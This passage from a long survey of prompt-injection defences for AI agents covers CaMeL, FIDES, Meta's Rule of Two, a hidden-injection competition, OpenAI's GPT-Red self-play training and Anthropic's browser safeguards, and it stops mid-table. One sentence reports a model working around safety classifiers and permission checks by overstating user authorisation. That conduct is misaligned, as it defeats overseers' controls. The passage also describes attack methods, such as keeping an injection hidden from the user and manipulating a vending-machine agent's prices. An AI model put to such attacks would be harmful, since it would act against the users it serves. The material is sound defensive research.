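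Only 20 of the 13,935 attacks that Xu and colleagues tried succeeded, and 17 of those were against a single small model. CaMeL's designers had found two successful attacks in their own evaluation, but Garby and colleagues explain why neither counts against the design. In one, the user had told the agent to follow payment instructions in a file, which CaMeL's threat model excludes. In the other, the agent had only quoted a hotel review, which AgentDojo's scoring wrongly counted as a successful attack.

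Much of this security comes from writing the program in advance. Garby and colleagues found that in 97 of the 144 test cases in the banking environment, the attack needed a tool call or file that the user's task would never involve. A program written for such a task contains nothing for the attacker to exploit, so the policies matter in the other 47 cases.

CaMeL makes agents much less useful, though studies differ on how much. Tallam and Miller cite an early figure of 67% of tasks completed. *SecureClaw* (2026), which ran an adapted version of the released code, reports that CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of the 97 tasks.

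One reason for the variation is that some models are bad at writing the programs. For eight of the 15 models Xu and colleagues tested, more than 15% of runs ended without a working program. For the worst model, the figure was 68%.

Policies can also reduce how many tasks the agent completes. Garby and colleagues ran CaMeL with GPT-5.2 on the banking tasks, and it completed 66.7% without policies and 37.5% with them. Both rates are very uncertain because there were only 16 tasks, each run three times. But GPT-5.2 wrote the programs in both cases, which suggests that strict policies can make an agent much less useful even when the model is capable.

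CaMeL compares better under attack, at least with GPT-4o. It completed 54.5% of users' tasks, compared with 50.0% for the undefended agent, which the attacks often diverted from its work. The smaller models, however, completed 27.2% with CaMeL and 50.2% without it.

The CaMeL paper reports that CaMeL uses 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as an undefended agent. Xu and colleagues measured 93,700 tokens per run for CaMeL and 28,000 for the undefended agent. The difference arose partly because a model could spend up to ten rounds repairing a faulty program. CaMeL also failed more often, so it used about six times as many tokens for each task completed under attack.

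### Whether the loss of usefulness is worth it

Few people would accept an assistant that fails at half of what they ask. The main reply is that CaMeL lowers the completion rate less for better models. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested five models on AssetOpsBench, a set of professional tasks that an orchestrator divides among several agents. CaMeL reduced the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, but by only 13.4 for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. This makes sense because writing a complete program for a task in advance takes more skill than reacting to each result. But they ran CaMeL without policies, so the reduction would probably be greater in a real service.

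Simpler defences can also match CaMeL's resistance to attacks on AgentDojo. Bhagwatkar and colleagues used a language model to remove suspicious content from tool outputs. With GPT-4o, this filter reduced the attack success rate to zero while the agent completed 74.1% of tasks, far more than with CaMeL. In Peters-Gill and colleagues' multi-agent version of AgentDojo, GPT-5.5 resisted every attack with no added defence.

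These results cast more doubt on the benchmark than on CaMeL. Bhagwatkar and colleagues conclude from their own success that AgentDojo's attacks are too weak, and Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that GPT-5.5 might not resist stronger, adaptive attacks. A filter has to recognise each new attack, but CaMeL controls tool calls without having to recognise any. Whether its guarantee is worth the failed tasks therefore depends on how much harm an attack could do. It may be worth many failed tasks for an assistant that can make bank transfers, but probably not for one that only sorts newsletters.

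### Policies, and users who approve everything

CaMeL's designers concede that somebody has to write and maintain the policies. Each tool has its own policy, and Tallam and Miller expect a company with hundreds of tools to end up with duplicated and inconsistent rules. They recommend shared rules in a language designed for access control, so that the company writes a rule such as "share only within the company" only once.

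Xu and colleagues propose CapLite, which derives its rules automatically from the tools' descriptions. It lets an agent send or change something only if the user's request states the recipient, amount or object. None of the 13,935 attacks succeeded against it, and it needed only 17,100 tokens per run. But it completed just 28.1% of tasks, about as many as CaMeL on the same models.

In the example with Bob, his address is in the notes, not the request, so CapLite would have to ask the user. CapLite therefore shifts some of the developer's work to the user.

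A person who gets too many questions may start approving everything, a problem CaMeL's designers call "user fatigue". Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also warn that tired or overloaded people approve unsafe actions. When that happens, an attack that the interpreter caught goes through.

Tallam and Miller propose asking fewer questions by sorting actions by risk. Reading a calendar would need only a basic check, moving a file might need a quick confirmation, and a bank transfer would need full checks and stronger approval. This is sensible, but they didn't test it on users. An explicit program could also make each question easier to answer, since the interpreter tracks where data came from and can show the user that, for example, an address came from the meeting notes.

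### Tasks whose plan depends on what the agent reads

A program written in advance suits a request to send Bob a document, but not a request to do whatever a client's email asks, because the right actions are unknown until the email is read.

Garby and colleagues saw a model try anyway on a banking task that required the agent to follow the instructions in a file. In two runs without policies, the privileged model wrote a program that let the file's contents determine which tools to use, and the attack succeeded. Control-flow integrity had technically held, since every action was in the program, but the program no longer limited what the agent did.

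*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) describes a more flexible design called FIDES. Its planner works one step at a time, so it can use earlier results to choose the next step. FIDES labels every result as trusted or untrusted and public or private. It hides a result in a variable only if showing it to the planner would make the conversation less trusted or more confidential. The planner can see other results directly, and policies still control where the hidden ones can go.

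An agent that operates a computer through its screen seems an even worse fit for CaMeL. It normally looks at the screen before every click, but CaMeL doesn't let its planner see the screen because it may show text from outsiders.

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) gets around this by having the planner write one long program in advance, with many branches for what might appear on the screen, such as a cookie notice covering the page. A quarantined model describes the screen, a check compares that description with the program's expected screen content, and the interpreter picks the matching branch. These programs averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about five and four for CaMeL on AgentDojo.

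Foerster and colleagues tested the design on 109 tasks that an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed without protection. The protected agent completed 28% of them on the first try and 57% within five tries. The 57% figure applies only if someone can identify the successful try, and on a real computer the failed tries might already have changed some files. The protected agent used 1.88 times as many tokens as the unprotected one.

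The paper also reports that protection improved the results of a small open-weight agent by 19%, but this figure seems to compare three tries by the protected agent with one try by the unprotected agent. On the first try, the protected agent completed 51 of 339 tasks, and the unprotected agent completed 60.

Foerster and colleagues describe a weakness they call branch steering, in which misleading content on the screen can deceive the quarantined model and send the agent down the wrong branch of a legitimate program. The extra checks they tried didn't reliably prevent this. Policies are also harder to write for a computer-use agent, because they have to cover clicks instead of calls to named tools. The guarantee still rules out actions that the program doesn't contain, but an attacker has more branches to steer the agent into when the program has 40 than when it has four.

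### Agents that call other agents

CaMeL's guarantee can also fail when several agents work together, even if each one uses CaMeL correctly. Suppose an orchestrator includes text from a database agent in an instruction to an email agent. Because the orchestrator is the email agent's user, the email agent's planner treats the whole message as trusted, including anything an outsider planted in the database. Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrated this failure with three CaMeL agents running on GPT-5.2.

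The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, divides each message between agents into two parts. One is an instruction that the receiving planner can read, and the interpreter ensures that it contains nothing derived from a tool's output. The other holds the outside data, which the planner can't see, and that data's tags. Averaged over five models and 949 test cases per model, the attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. On AssetOpsBench, the change lowered the task completion rate by another 3.2 percentage points on average, and by less than one point for the two strongest models.

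The attacks that multi-CaMeL prevented were rare in this test. But every successful attack on the individual CaMeL agents was of this kind, so an attacker who knew about the weakness would presumably concentrate on it.

### Simpler designs

CaMeL is the most elaborate of six patterns that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe for building agents that resist prompt injection. All six follow the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any harmful action.

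| Pattern | How it works | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Nothing for planted text to exploit, but the agent can do little |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before reading anything | Planted text can change what the calls contain |
| Map-reduce | A separate model without dangerous tools reads each document and gives a restricted answer, such as yes or no | A document can get itself misclassified |
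| Dual LLM | Willison's split between privileged and quarantined models | Extracted values can be wrong |
| Code then execute | The model writes a program in advance, as in CaMeL | Planted text can change the content of a message |
| Context minimisation | The software removes the user's request before the model writes its answer | Other text that the model still reads |

The last pattern mainly defends against users who attack the service themselves, for instance by trying to talk a sales chatbot into a large discount. For an email and calendar assistant, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest the plan-then-execute, dual LLM or code-then-execute pattern. A customer service bot may need only the action selector, which saves its developer from building an interpreter.

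Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is simpler still. It lists three properties and says that an agent should have no more than two of them in one session unless a person, or some other reliable check, supervises it:

- It processes untrustworthy inputs.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside world.

Willison had already warned about a similar combination. Copilot had all three properties when researchers found EchoLeak. Meta describes how an email assistant could give up any one of them. The assistant could read mail only from trusted senders, work without access to private data, or send a message only if the recipient is trusted or a person has checked it.

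A developer can apply the rule before writing any code, but it is much coarser than CaMeL because it is based on what the whole agent can do in a session, while CaMeL tracks where each value came from. The assistant in the example with Bob has all three properties, so Meta's rule would require supervision. CaMeL lets the assistant work alone until a value from the notes is about to reach an unknown address. Meta acknowledges that a person may approve a warning without reading it, and that the rule doesn't prevent less serious harm, such as false information in an answer.

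### Use in products

Data-flow policies have started to appear in software that companies can use. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced on 20 May that FIDES was available in Agent Framework, its software for building agents. FIDES's labels pass automatically from one tool call to the next. Microsoft says most agents instead rely on a cautious system prompt or a handmade list of permitted actions, neither of which gives a guarantee.

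Sequrity AI, a security company where one of CaMeL's designers works, describes an agent based on CaMeL in its API documentation. Both companies supply components to other developers, who still have to decide which sources to trust and what each tool may do with the data.

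## OpenAI's automated attacker and the training of GPT-5.6

CaMeL's designers assume that planted text will sometimes deceive the model. OpenAI has worked to make this happen less often by training a model called GPT-Red to write prompt injections, then training GPT-5.6, the model family it released in July 2026, to resist them. This is a model-level defence, like Google's hardening of Gemini. OpenAI reused the scenarios of a public competition to measure the result.

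### A competition in which attacks had to stay hidden

The security company Gray Swan ran the competition in late 2025, with help from AI companies and government institutes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. About 3.2% of the attempts (8,648) succeeded.

The competition had 41 scenarios. In 18 the agent called tools, in 15 it worked on code, and in 8 it operated a computer through its screen. Each scenario had an honest user with an ordinary task and one place where an outsider could plausibly put text. The harmful action was always close to the agent's normal work. For example, an agent sorting email might mark a message about a contract deadline as read, so the user misses it.

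The attack also had to stay hidden from the user. Agents produce long logs of their tool calls, which few people read, so a user will probably accept the result if the final message looks normal. In most scenarios, ordinary code checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a language model checked whether the final message gave the attack away. An attack had to pass both checks. (Nine scenarios used only one of them.)

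Because of this rule, agents did harm more often than the success rates suggest. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the least robust model, took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and about 53% of those attacks also stayed hidden:

0.16 × 0.53 ≈ 0.085, or 8.5%.

Attacks on Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model, succeeded 0.5% of the time. Only about 24% of the attacks that made it take the harmful action also stayed hidden, which implies that it took that action in about 2% of attempts. When the attack didn't stay hidden, the user had a chance to notice, but only after the agent had acted.

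These are rates per attempt, and the rates per scenario are far higher. Dziemian and colleagues excluded the four trial-round scenarios and counted the other 37. At least one attack succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 13 of them, and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37.

More capable models were not reliably more robust. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had similar scores on a difficult science test, but attacks on Gemini succeeded nearly twice as often. Robustness seemed to depend more on which company had trained the model than on how capable it was.

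### A steady rate of successful attacks

For every model, successful attacks grew roughly in proportion to attempts. The growth would have slowed if participants had been running out of ideas. Opus 4.5 faced about 12,000 attempts, so even a 0.5% success rate produced about 60 successful attacks, and nothing suggests that another 12,000 attempts would have produced many fewer.

A steady average can still hide a lot of variation. In 24 of the 37 scenarios, nobody beat Opus 4.5. Participants could also reuse a successful attack elsewhere. For a few models the rate rose for a while, possibly because participants had found an approach that worked in many scenarios. One group of almost identical attacks succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models.

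Dziemian and colleagues also tried 2,679 successful attacks on other models. Attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded against the other models at rates from 44% to 81%, but none of the attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5. A developer who collects attacks by testing weak models will therefore learn little about how to protect a strong one.

### Why this was not a test of a service

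The organisers wrote each conversation in advance, up to the point where the agent reads the planted text. The agent then had a single turn, in which it could make several tool calls. This let them compare 13 models under the same conditions, but it removed most of what surrounds a model in a product.

The planted text always reached the model, whereas in a real service a spam filter might remove it or a search might not retrieve it. Participants could read the whole conversation before they wrote the attack, and they knew which tool call they had to cause. No user was there to approve or reject an action. Dziemian and colleagues also asked the companies to switch off any filters they normally ran around their models.

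For these reasons, the researchers describe their rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable an agent is within a single turn. The bound does not cover attacks that span several turns. Most of the models also ran without their reasoning mode, which may have made them easier to attack. When they replayed the collected attacks on Kimi K2, 30% succeeded with reasoning and 35% without it.

The realism of the conversation may also affect whether an attack succeeds. Attacks succeeded in 4.8% of attempts against tool-using agents but only 2.5% against coding agents. The coding scenarios came from transcripts of real work, and Dziemian and colleagues suspect that these looked more like the material companies use in safety training.

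Although the competition tested only models, the paper on it concludes that model training is not enough and calls for system-level defences that keep untrusted text from controlling what an agent does.

### The instruction hierarchy

OpenAI trains its models to rank instructions by source, an approach its researchers introduced in 2024 and call the instruction hierarchy. System messages rank highest, followed by the developer's instructions, then the user's, and finally anything a tool returns. When two instructions conflict, the model should follow the higher-ranked one. An instruction in a stranger's email has the lowest rank, so an email assistant should treat it as text to summarise rather than a command to follow.

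An attacker can try to break this ranking at two levels. In an indirect prompt injection, text from a tool overrides the user's instructions. OpenAI also tests for direct prompt injections, in which the user tries to override the system message or the developer's instructions, for instance to obtain a PIN that the developer has told the model to keep secret. A direct injection resembles a jailbreak, but the rule it breaks may come from one developer and may not involve anything dangerous.

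Only training enforces this ranking, so a model that has learned it can still apply it incorrectly. CaMeL's interpreter, by contrast, blocks a forbidden tool call regardless of the model's output. In a post on this training, OpenAI reports that extra practice with conflicting instructions raised GPT-5 Mini's score from 0.84 to 0.95 on conflicts between the system message and the user, and from 0.83 to 0.95 on conflicts between the developer and the user. The score stayed at 0.86 on conflicts between the system message and the developer. The training may also have made ordinary conversation slightly worse, since a measure of how much people liked the answers fell from 0.46 to 0.40.

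Other protections also depend on the hierarchy. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the rules on when the model must ask a user to confirm a risky action are part of the system message. OpenAI can change these rules quickly, without retraining the model. But an injection that leads the model to disregard its system message could defeat the confirmation step.

### An attacker with limited powers

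Before GPT-Red, companies trained their models on attacks from human red-teamers, other language models, and real use. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues argue in *GPT-Red* (2026) that these collections are too small, and that a model can learn to resist the patterns in them but remain vulnerable to an attacker who adapts. They wanted an attacker that would keep finding new weaknesses as the model improved.

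OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an earlier automated attacker for the company's browser agent. OpenAI trained this attacker with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outcomes. GPT-Red applies the same idea to many more kinds of task, including web search, email, calendars, coding and images.

An attacker that could change anything would learn tricks that no outsider could use, such as rewriting the user's request. Wallace and colleagues therefore gave GPT-Red a narrow threat model:

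- It can change one tool response, or a few files that an outsider might plausibly have supplied.
- It usually sees the user's latest message and the original text that it is altering.
- It can try out attacks on the defending model a limited number of times.
- Software and language models check the final attack, which earns no reward if it breaks the rules.

After a trial, the limits sometimes let GPT-Red see everything the defender did, and often let it see the probabilities the defender assigned to each word. Someone who emails a stranger's assistant sees neither, so GPT-Red is a tougher opponent than most real attackers would be with the same number of tries.

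The trials are valuable because GPT-Red can learn from each one. In an early experiment, Wallace and colleagues compared an attacker that made independent attempts with one that could revise its attack after each attempt. With the same number of attempts, the second succeeded in more scenarios, and its lead grew with more attempts.

### Training by self-play

GPT-Red and the defending models trained together, a method that researchers call self-play. One round goes like this:

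1. The training software picks a task for the defender, such as researching a question on the web, and one of several defending models.
2. It picks a place where GPT-Red may put text and a harmful goal, such as getting the defender to send out private data. (The data in these exercises is simulated.)
3. GPT-Red writes an attack, tries it on the defender, revises it, and submits a final version.
4. The software checks the attack against the rules, inserts it, and lets the defender continue from there.
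5. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack reaches its goal. The defender earns one for ignoring the attack and completing the user's task.
6. Training then makes the behaviour that earned a reward more likely in both models.

The defender has to finish the task so that it doesn't learn to stop work whenever it reads anything suspicious. Google trained Gemini on correct answers for the same reason.

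As the defenders learned to resist one kind of attack, GPT-Red succeeded less often until it found another. Wallace and colleagues tested whether training the attacker alongside the defenders was worthwhile by training a smaller GPT-5 model against three kinds of attacker. Two were ordinary language models that did not learn during the training, though one could try out its attacks first. The third trained by self-play. The model that faced the third attacker improved fastest on tests outside its training and ended up the most robust.

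Early versions of GPT-Red often had only one defender to attack and settled on a narrow range of attacks, because an attacker that can reliably beat its only defender gains nothing by finding another way to do it. Wallace and colleagues therefore used many defenders with different strengths. In one experiment, they trained an attacker against nine models, then tried the attacks that had beaten each model on the other eight. Many did not work on the other models, which suggests that the attacker had learned to look for each model's particular weaknesses.

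OpenAI built GPT-Red from GPT-5.5 and used about as much computing power to train it as it used for the reinforcement learning of a main GPT-5 model. Wallace and colleagues call this the largest documented safety training run. OpenAI uses GPT-Red only internally, because a model that writes effective prompt injections would be as useful to criminals as to the company.

### GPT-Red against human attackers

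OpenAI's announcement, *GPT‑Red* (2026), reports that GPT-Red found a successful attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of the competition's scenarios, compared with 13% for human red-teamers. These scenarios were not part of GPT-Red's training.

The 13% figure for humans is probably an average over individual attacks, not the share of scenarios in which at least one person succeeded, because participants in the original competition beat even the most robust model in 35% of scenarios. If so, the comparison exaggerates GPT-Red's lead by setting typical human attacks against the best GPT-Red could do after repeated trials. An untrained GPT-5.5 did about as well as the humans with one try and much better when it could test and revise its attacks, so part of GPT-Red's advantage comes from having repeated trials.

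Wallace and colleagues make a further reservation, which is that people may think of scenarios or kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not consider.

### How robust GPT-5.6 became

OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks in training GPT-5.6, and weaker forerunners in training the models just before it. It then tested GPT-5.6 in several ways:

| Test | Attacks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Competition scenarios, rerun | New ones from GPT-Red, which adapted to the model | Fewer than 4% of attempts succeeded |
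| Competition scenarios, replayed | The human participants' recorded attacks | None succeeded |
| Held-out tests | Attacks and tasks that OpenAI had kept out of training | The model resisted between just over 50% and 89% |
| Direct prompt injections | New ones from GPT-Red | About 0.05% of attempts succeeded against the largest model |

The first two rows are another example of the gap between adaptive and static tests.

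TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that indirect injections succeeded 3.77% of the time against Sol, the largest of the three GPT-5.6 models, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna, the smallest. Once again, the more capable models were less robust, though the differences are small.

These are shares of single attempts. If every attempt had a 3.77% chance and the attempts were independent, an attacker would need about 18 of them for an even chance of success:

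1 − (1 − 0.0377)^18 ≈ 50%.

GPT-Red's attempts are not independent, but the calculation still shows why a rate below 4% would be worrying in a model with no other protection.

Wallace and colleagues point out that the rerun used no system-level mitigations, so its results overstate how often a real attacker would succeed. The size of the overstatement is unknown because nobody measured what share of these particular attacks the filters and confirmation requests in OpenAI's products would have stopped. A filter's record against ordinary attacks isn't a reliable guide to that share, since the filter may tend to miss the same attacks that succeed against the model.

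GPT-5.6 did worse on the held-out tests, which are probably more informative. OpenAI trained it on the weaker half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks and kept the stronger half for testing. It also held out everything involving coding agents and one dataset from each area, such as web search. In the worst of these tests, nearly half of the attacks still worked.

OpenAI had picked these attacks because they had worked before, so an average attack would succeed less often against GPT-5.6. Some of the apparent failures are grading errors or ambiguous cases. But the results were much worse than those in the competition scenarios, so the rate below 4% may not apply to an unusual application.

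Older fixed tests had become too easy to reveal such differences. The system card gives these scores, where 1 is perfect:

| Fixed test | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injections through connected services | 0.649 | 0.971 | 0.998 | 1.000 |
| Stronger injections through search and other tools | 0.423 | 0.568 | 0.697 | 0.910 |

GPT-5.4 still failed about 30% of the harder test, though the problem looked almost solved from the first row alone.

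A model can also become more robust by losing some of its abilities or refusing more legitimate requests. OpenAI says it checked for this and found that the training did not affect GPT-5.6's ordinary abilities or make it refuse legitimate requests by default. The announcement gives no figures for either claim.

### A coding agent and a vending machine

OpenAI also tried GPT-Red on two complete agents. The first was Codex, its coding agent, running on the small model GPT-5.4 mini. GPT-Red had to make Codex leak data in ten scenarios new to GPT-Red, and could apply what it learned in one scenario to the next. Wallace and colleagues gave the same job to GPT-5.5, which had not been trained as an attacker, and ran each attacker three times. Both made similar progress on the easier scenarios, but GPT-5.5 then stalled, while GPT-Red also succeeded in some of the harder ones.

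The second target was a vending machine in OpenAI's office. An AI agent built by the company Andon Labs runs it, talking to customers on Slack, keeping track of the stock, setting prices and ordering products. GPT-Red received a description of the system and a simulated copy to practise on, along with three goals:

- cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, the lowest price allowed
- order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for 50 cents
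- cancel another customer's order

GPT-Red achieved all three on the real machine. Of OpenAI's experiments with GPT-Red, this is the closest to an end-to-end test, because success meant a real change to a price or an order. It also shows that an attacker can practise on a copy and then succeed against the original, avoiding many failed attempts that an operator might have noticed.

The price limit is a small example of a system-level defence that was too loose. If software enforced the 50-cent minimum, it prevented giveaways but barely protected expensive items. A minimum based on what each item cost would have prevented the first two losses even if the model was completely deceived. The system could also allow an order to be cancelled only from the account of the customer who placed it. OpenAI disclosed the flaws and said in July that tests of new safeguards were under way.

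The two experiments show how strong the attacker is and that it can handle whole agents as well as the competition's prepared conversations, but neither measures the robustness of GPT-5.6.

### When more attacks produced a weaker defence

A strong attacker is useful for training only if the defender learns from its attacks. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this in November with two published red-teaming tools, RL-Hammer and PISmith. Each tool attacked the same small open-weight model, Qwen3-4B, on 560 practice tasks. PISmith seemed much better, beating the model on 69% of the tasks and collecting 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer beat it on 33% and collected 4,282.

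The researchers then trained one copy of the model on each collection and tested both copies on 40 tasks from AgentDojo, using three kinds of attack that neither had been trained on. They counted the worst result of the three. Attackers hijacked the copy trained on PISmith's larger collection in 47.5% of the tasks and the other copy in 27.5%.

They repeated the comparison with a second model and a second training method, which teaches the model to imitate correct runs. Here are the results as numbers of hijacked tasks out of 40. The last column is for a third attacker, which the researchers designed themselves:

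| Model and training method | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | PIPETTE's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 | 19 | 8 |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reinforcement learning | 10 | 11 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, imitation | 6 | 8 | 2 |

PISmith's collection gave the weaker defence in three of the four comparisons, but only the first gap is large, and the others are one or two tasks. Even the first gap would arise by chance about one time in ten if the copies were equally robust, assuming the two samples are independent. The direction of the results is also weak evidence, because if each comparison were equally likely to go either way, PISmith's collection would give the weaker defence in at least three of the four 31% of the time.

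The 40 tasks were also atypical. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) explains that the researchers chose them because simple attacks had already succeeded on them against the unprotected Qwen model. The rates therefore describe tasks on which that model was already known to be vulnerable.

The largest gap may also be partly due to the copy trained on RL-Hammer's attacks giving up more often. That copy was harder to hijack, but it completed only 55% of ordinary tasks, compared with 61% for the other copy. The reward that He and colleagues used in this comparison gives a score of zero both for stopping early and for obeying the attacker, so the training does not distinguish between the two mistakes.

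The researchers attribute this to both tools reusing a few approaches in new words. Both tools had features meant to encourage variety, but these measured differences in wording, which a tool can produce without changing its approach. To check this, He and colleagues had a language model sort the attacks by how they worked, and found that the collections soon stopped gaining new kinds of attack. Nobody has checked the language model's judgements against those of people, and the researchers do not say that lack of variety was the only cause.

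The third attacker supports their explanation, though. It earned an extra reward when an attack succeeded in a way its collection did not yet cover. It gathered 8,299 attacks on Qwen3-4B, more than either of the other attackers, and its collection produced the best defence in all four comparisons. So a large collection does no harm in itself, and the quality of the defence seems to depend on how many different weaknesses the collection exposes.

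He and colleagues combined this attacker with a new training method, which teaches an agent to check before each action whether it serves the user's request. They then let attacking software make up to about 250 attempts at each of the 40 tasks. The protected agents held up well:

| Model | Tasks hijacked, before | Tasks hijacked, after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.5% | 2.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 70% | 5% |
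| GPT-OSS-20B | 92.5% | 10% |

The last row shows results for GPT-OSS-20B, a small open-weight model that OpenAI had already trained to follow the instruction hierarchy. Before the extra training, a persistent attacker still hijacked it in 37 of the 40 tasks. The attacker that He and colleagues used had only four billion parameters. A stronger model, or an attacker with more attempts, might do better against the protected agents.

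### What the small study implies for GPT-Red

Experiments on models this small can show that an attacker's success rate is an unreliable guide to its value for training, but not how often the two diverge or whether they did for GPT-5.6, which is far larger and trained on a much wider range of tasks. Wallace and colleagues had also encountered repetitive attacks, and used many defenders to counter the repetition. In their smaller experiment, they measured how robust the defenders became rather than relying on GPT-Red's success rate alone.

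The study raises a doubt about how OpenAI tests the finished model, because GPT-Red both supplied the training attacks and produced the best-known results. If GPT-Red never produces a certain kind of attack, GPT-5.6 will not have learned to resist it, and a test with GPT-Red will not reveal the weakness. The recorded human attacks are a partial check, because people wrote them without GPT-Red's help, but they are old and fixed. The held-out tests vary the tasks more than the attacker.

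### GPT-6 Astra

The next generation did much better on the same kind of test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that Astra resisted 99.79% of GPT-Red's attempts at indirect prompt injection, up from 96.23%. The earlier figure matches GPT-5.6 Sol's failure rate of 3.77%, so failures fell about 18-fold in two months, to 0.21% of attempts. If attempts are again assumed to be independent, an attacker would need about 330 of them for an even chance of success, instead of 18. Astra also resisted 99.99% of direct injections. OpenAI has dropped the two older fixed tests because recent models do too well on them.

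Astra had more of the kind of training that GPT-Red provides, so part of the improvement may be specific to GPT-Red's style of attack. In Astra's fixed jailbreak tests, OpenAI took half of the prompts from an attacker that had supplied none of the training data, and Astra still refused a high share of those prompts. Reporting prompt injection results separately for such an attacker would show how much of the 99.79% carries over to attackers that Astra has not trained against.

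## Anthropic's browser and coding agents, with and without added safeguards

OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6 left out the filters and confirmation requests that its products use. Since August 2025, Anthropic has published results for its agents with and without such safeguards, first for a browser extension and later for coding and computer use. All of these tests concern indirect prompt injections.

### The browser pilot

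The Claude for Chrome extension lets Claude read pages, click buttons and fill in forms in the user's browser. Anthropic first gave it to 1,000 subscribers. Anthropic's *Piloting Claude for Chrome* lists deleted files, stolen data and unwanted payments as possible results of a prompt injection. In a later post, Anthropic explained that browsers add to the risk because any page, advertisement or embedded document can carry planted instructions, and because the agent can take many actions that an attacker could exploit.

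Anthropic's first defence was permissions. Users chose which sites Claude could visit, and Claude asked them before publishing, buying anything or sharing personal data. Anthropic also blocked Claude from some kinds of site, including financial services, which prevents some of the worst outcomes even if an attack goes undetected. It added instructions on handling sensitive data to the system prompt and began testing classifiers to detect suspicious instructions.

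Anthropic's red-teamers tried 123 test cases drawn from 29 scenarios. Attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without the new safeguards and 11.2% with them. On a separate set of four browser-specific attack types, the success rate fell from 35.7% to zero. The post does not give the size of that set, but five successes out of 14 would give 35.7%. If the set was that small, zero successes is compatible with a true rate of up to about 19%.

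All these tests used an optional autonomous mode, in which Claude asks for confirmation much less often, so the 11.2% figure excludes most of the protection an attentive user would provide. Willison (2025) still called it "a catastrophic failure rate" and doubted that anyone should release such an agent without fully reliable protection.

### Training and better classifiers

By November 2025, Anthropic was also using adversarial training, rewarding Claude during reinforcement learning for recognising instructions planted in simulated web pages and refusing to follow them. Improved classifiers scanned all outside content entering Claude's input, including images. When they flagged something, they changed how Claude behaved instead of blocking the content.

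For the November test, Anthropic used its own adaptive automated attacker, which combined techniques already known to work and had 100 attempts in each environment. Sonnet 4, an older model, fell for 13.8% of the attacks it encountered without added safeguards, 10.7% with the pilot's safeguards and 2.0% with the improved ones. Opus 4.5, the newest model, fell for 8.0%, 7.6% and 1.4%, respectively.

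Switching from Sonnet 4 to Opus 4.5 prevented about 40% of the successful attacks. The improved safeguards prevented at least 80% for each of the four models tested, compared with 5% to 22% for the pilot's safeguards. Anthropic said that even an attack success rate of about 1% was a meaningful risk.

### A classifier in place of most confirmations

Anthropic released the extension to all paying users in August 2026. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available*, Claude can now act without asking the user to approve each step. A second classifier reviews every action just before it happens, compares it with the user's original request, and blocks it if the two do not match.

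Anthropic calls the classifiers on incoming content "probes", and the combination of probes and action classifier "auto mode". Auto mode is the default in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The action classifier relies on judgement instead of the rules that CaMeL's interpreter applies, so nobody has to write a policy for each tool, but it offers no guarantee. Auto mode also spares users the constant approval requests that lead people to approve everything, though they can switch back to manual approval.

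The two layers seem likely to miss different attacks. A probe has to detect a planted instruction, whereas the action classifier only has to detect that the user never asked for what Claude is about to do. An action classifier also has to work when the agent itself is too eager. In fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored internally, Anthropic found its newest model at the time working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks to finish a task, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised.

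Auto mode has drawbacks for honest users. The action check can see the latest screenshot of the browser, and Anthropic may keep a copy, according to its help page. The posts on the extension do not report how often the probes or the action classifier interfere with legitimate work.

By the time of the general release, the November test had become too easy. No attack in it succeeded against three of the newer models, even with the probes and action classifier switched off. Anthropic replaced it with a test that used stronger attacks from professional red-teamers. In the new test, 17.6% of the attacks that reached Opus 4.5 succeeded without added safeguards, and 16.7% succeeded with the best safeguards of November 2025.

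The same safeguards stopped over 80% of otherwise successful attacks in one test but about 5% in the next, most likely because the classifiers had learned to recognise the older kinds of attack. The newer Opus 5 did much better even without safeguards, with an attack success rate of 3.8%, and the current probes and action classifier reduced that to zero.

### Results by setting

The September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 covers all three settings. Anthropic has since released Fable 5.2, but the September card allows a direct comparison with Fable 5 under the same conditions. In the table, percentages are shares of attempts, and the numbers in brackets are scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded:

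| Setting | Attempts per scenario | Fable 5, without safeguards | Fable 5, with | Fable 5.1, without safeguards | Fable 5.1, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
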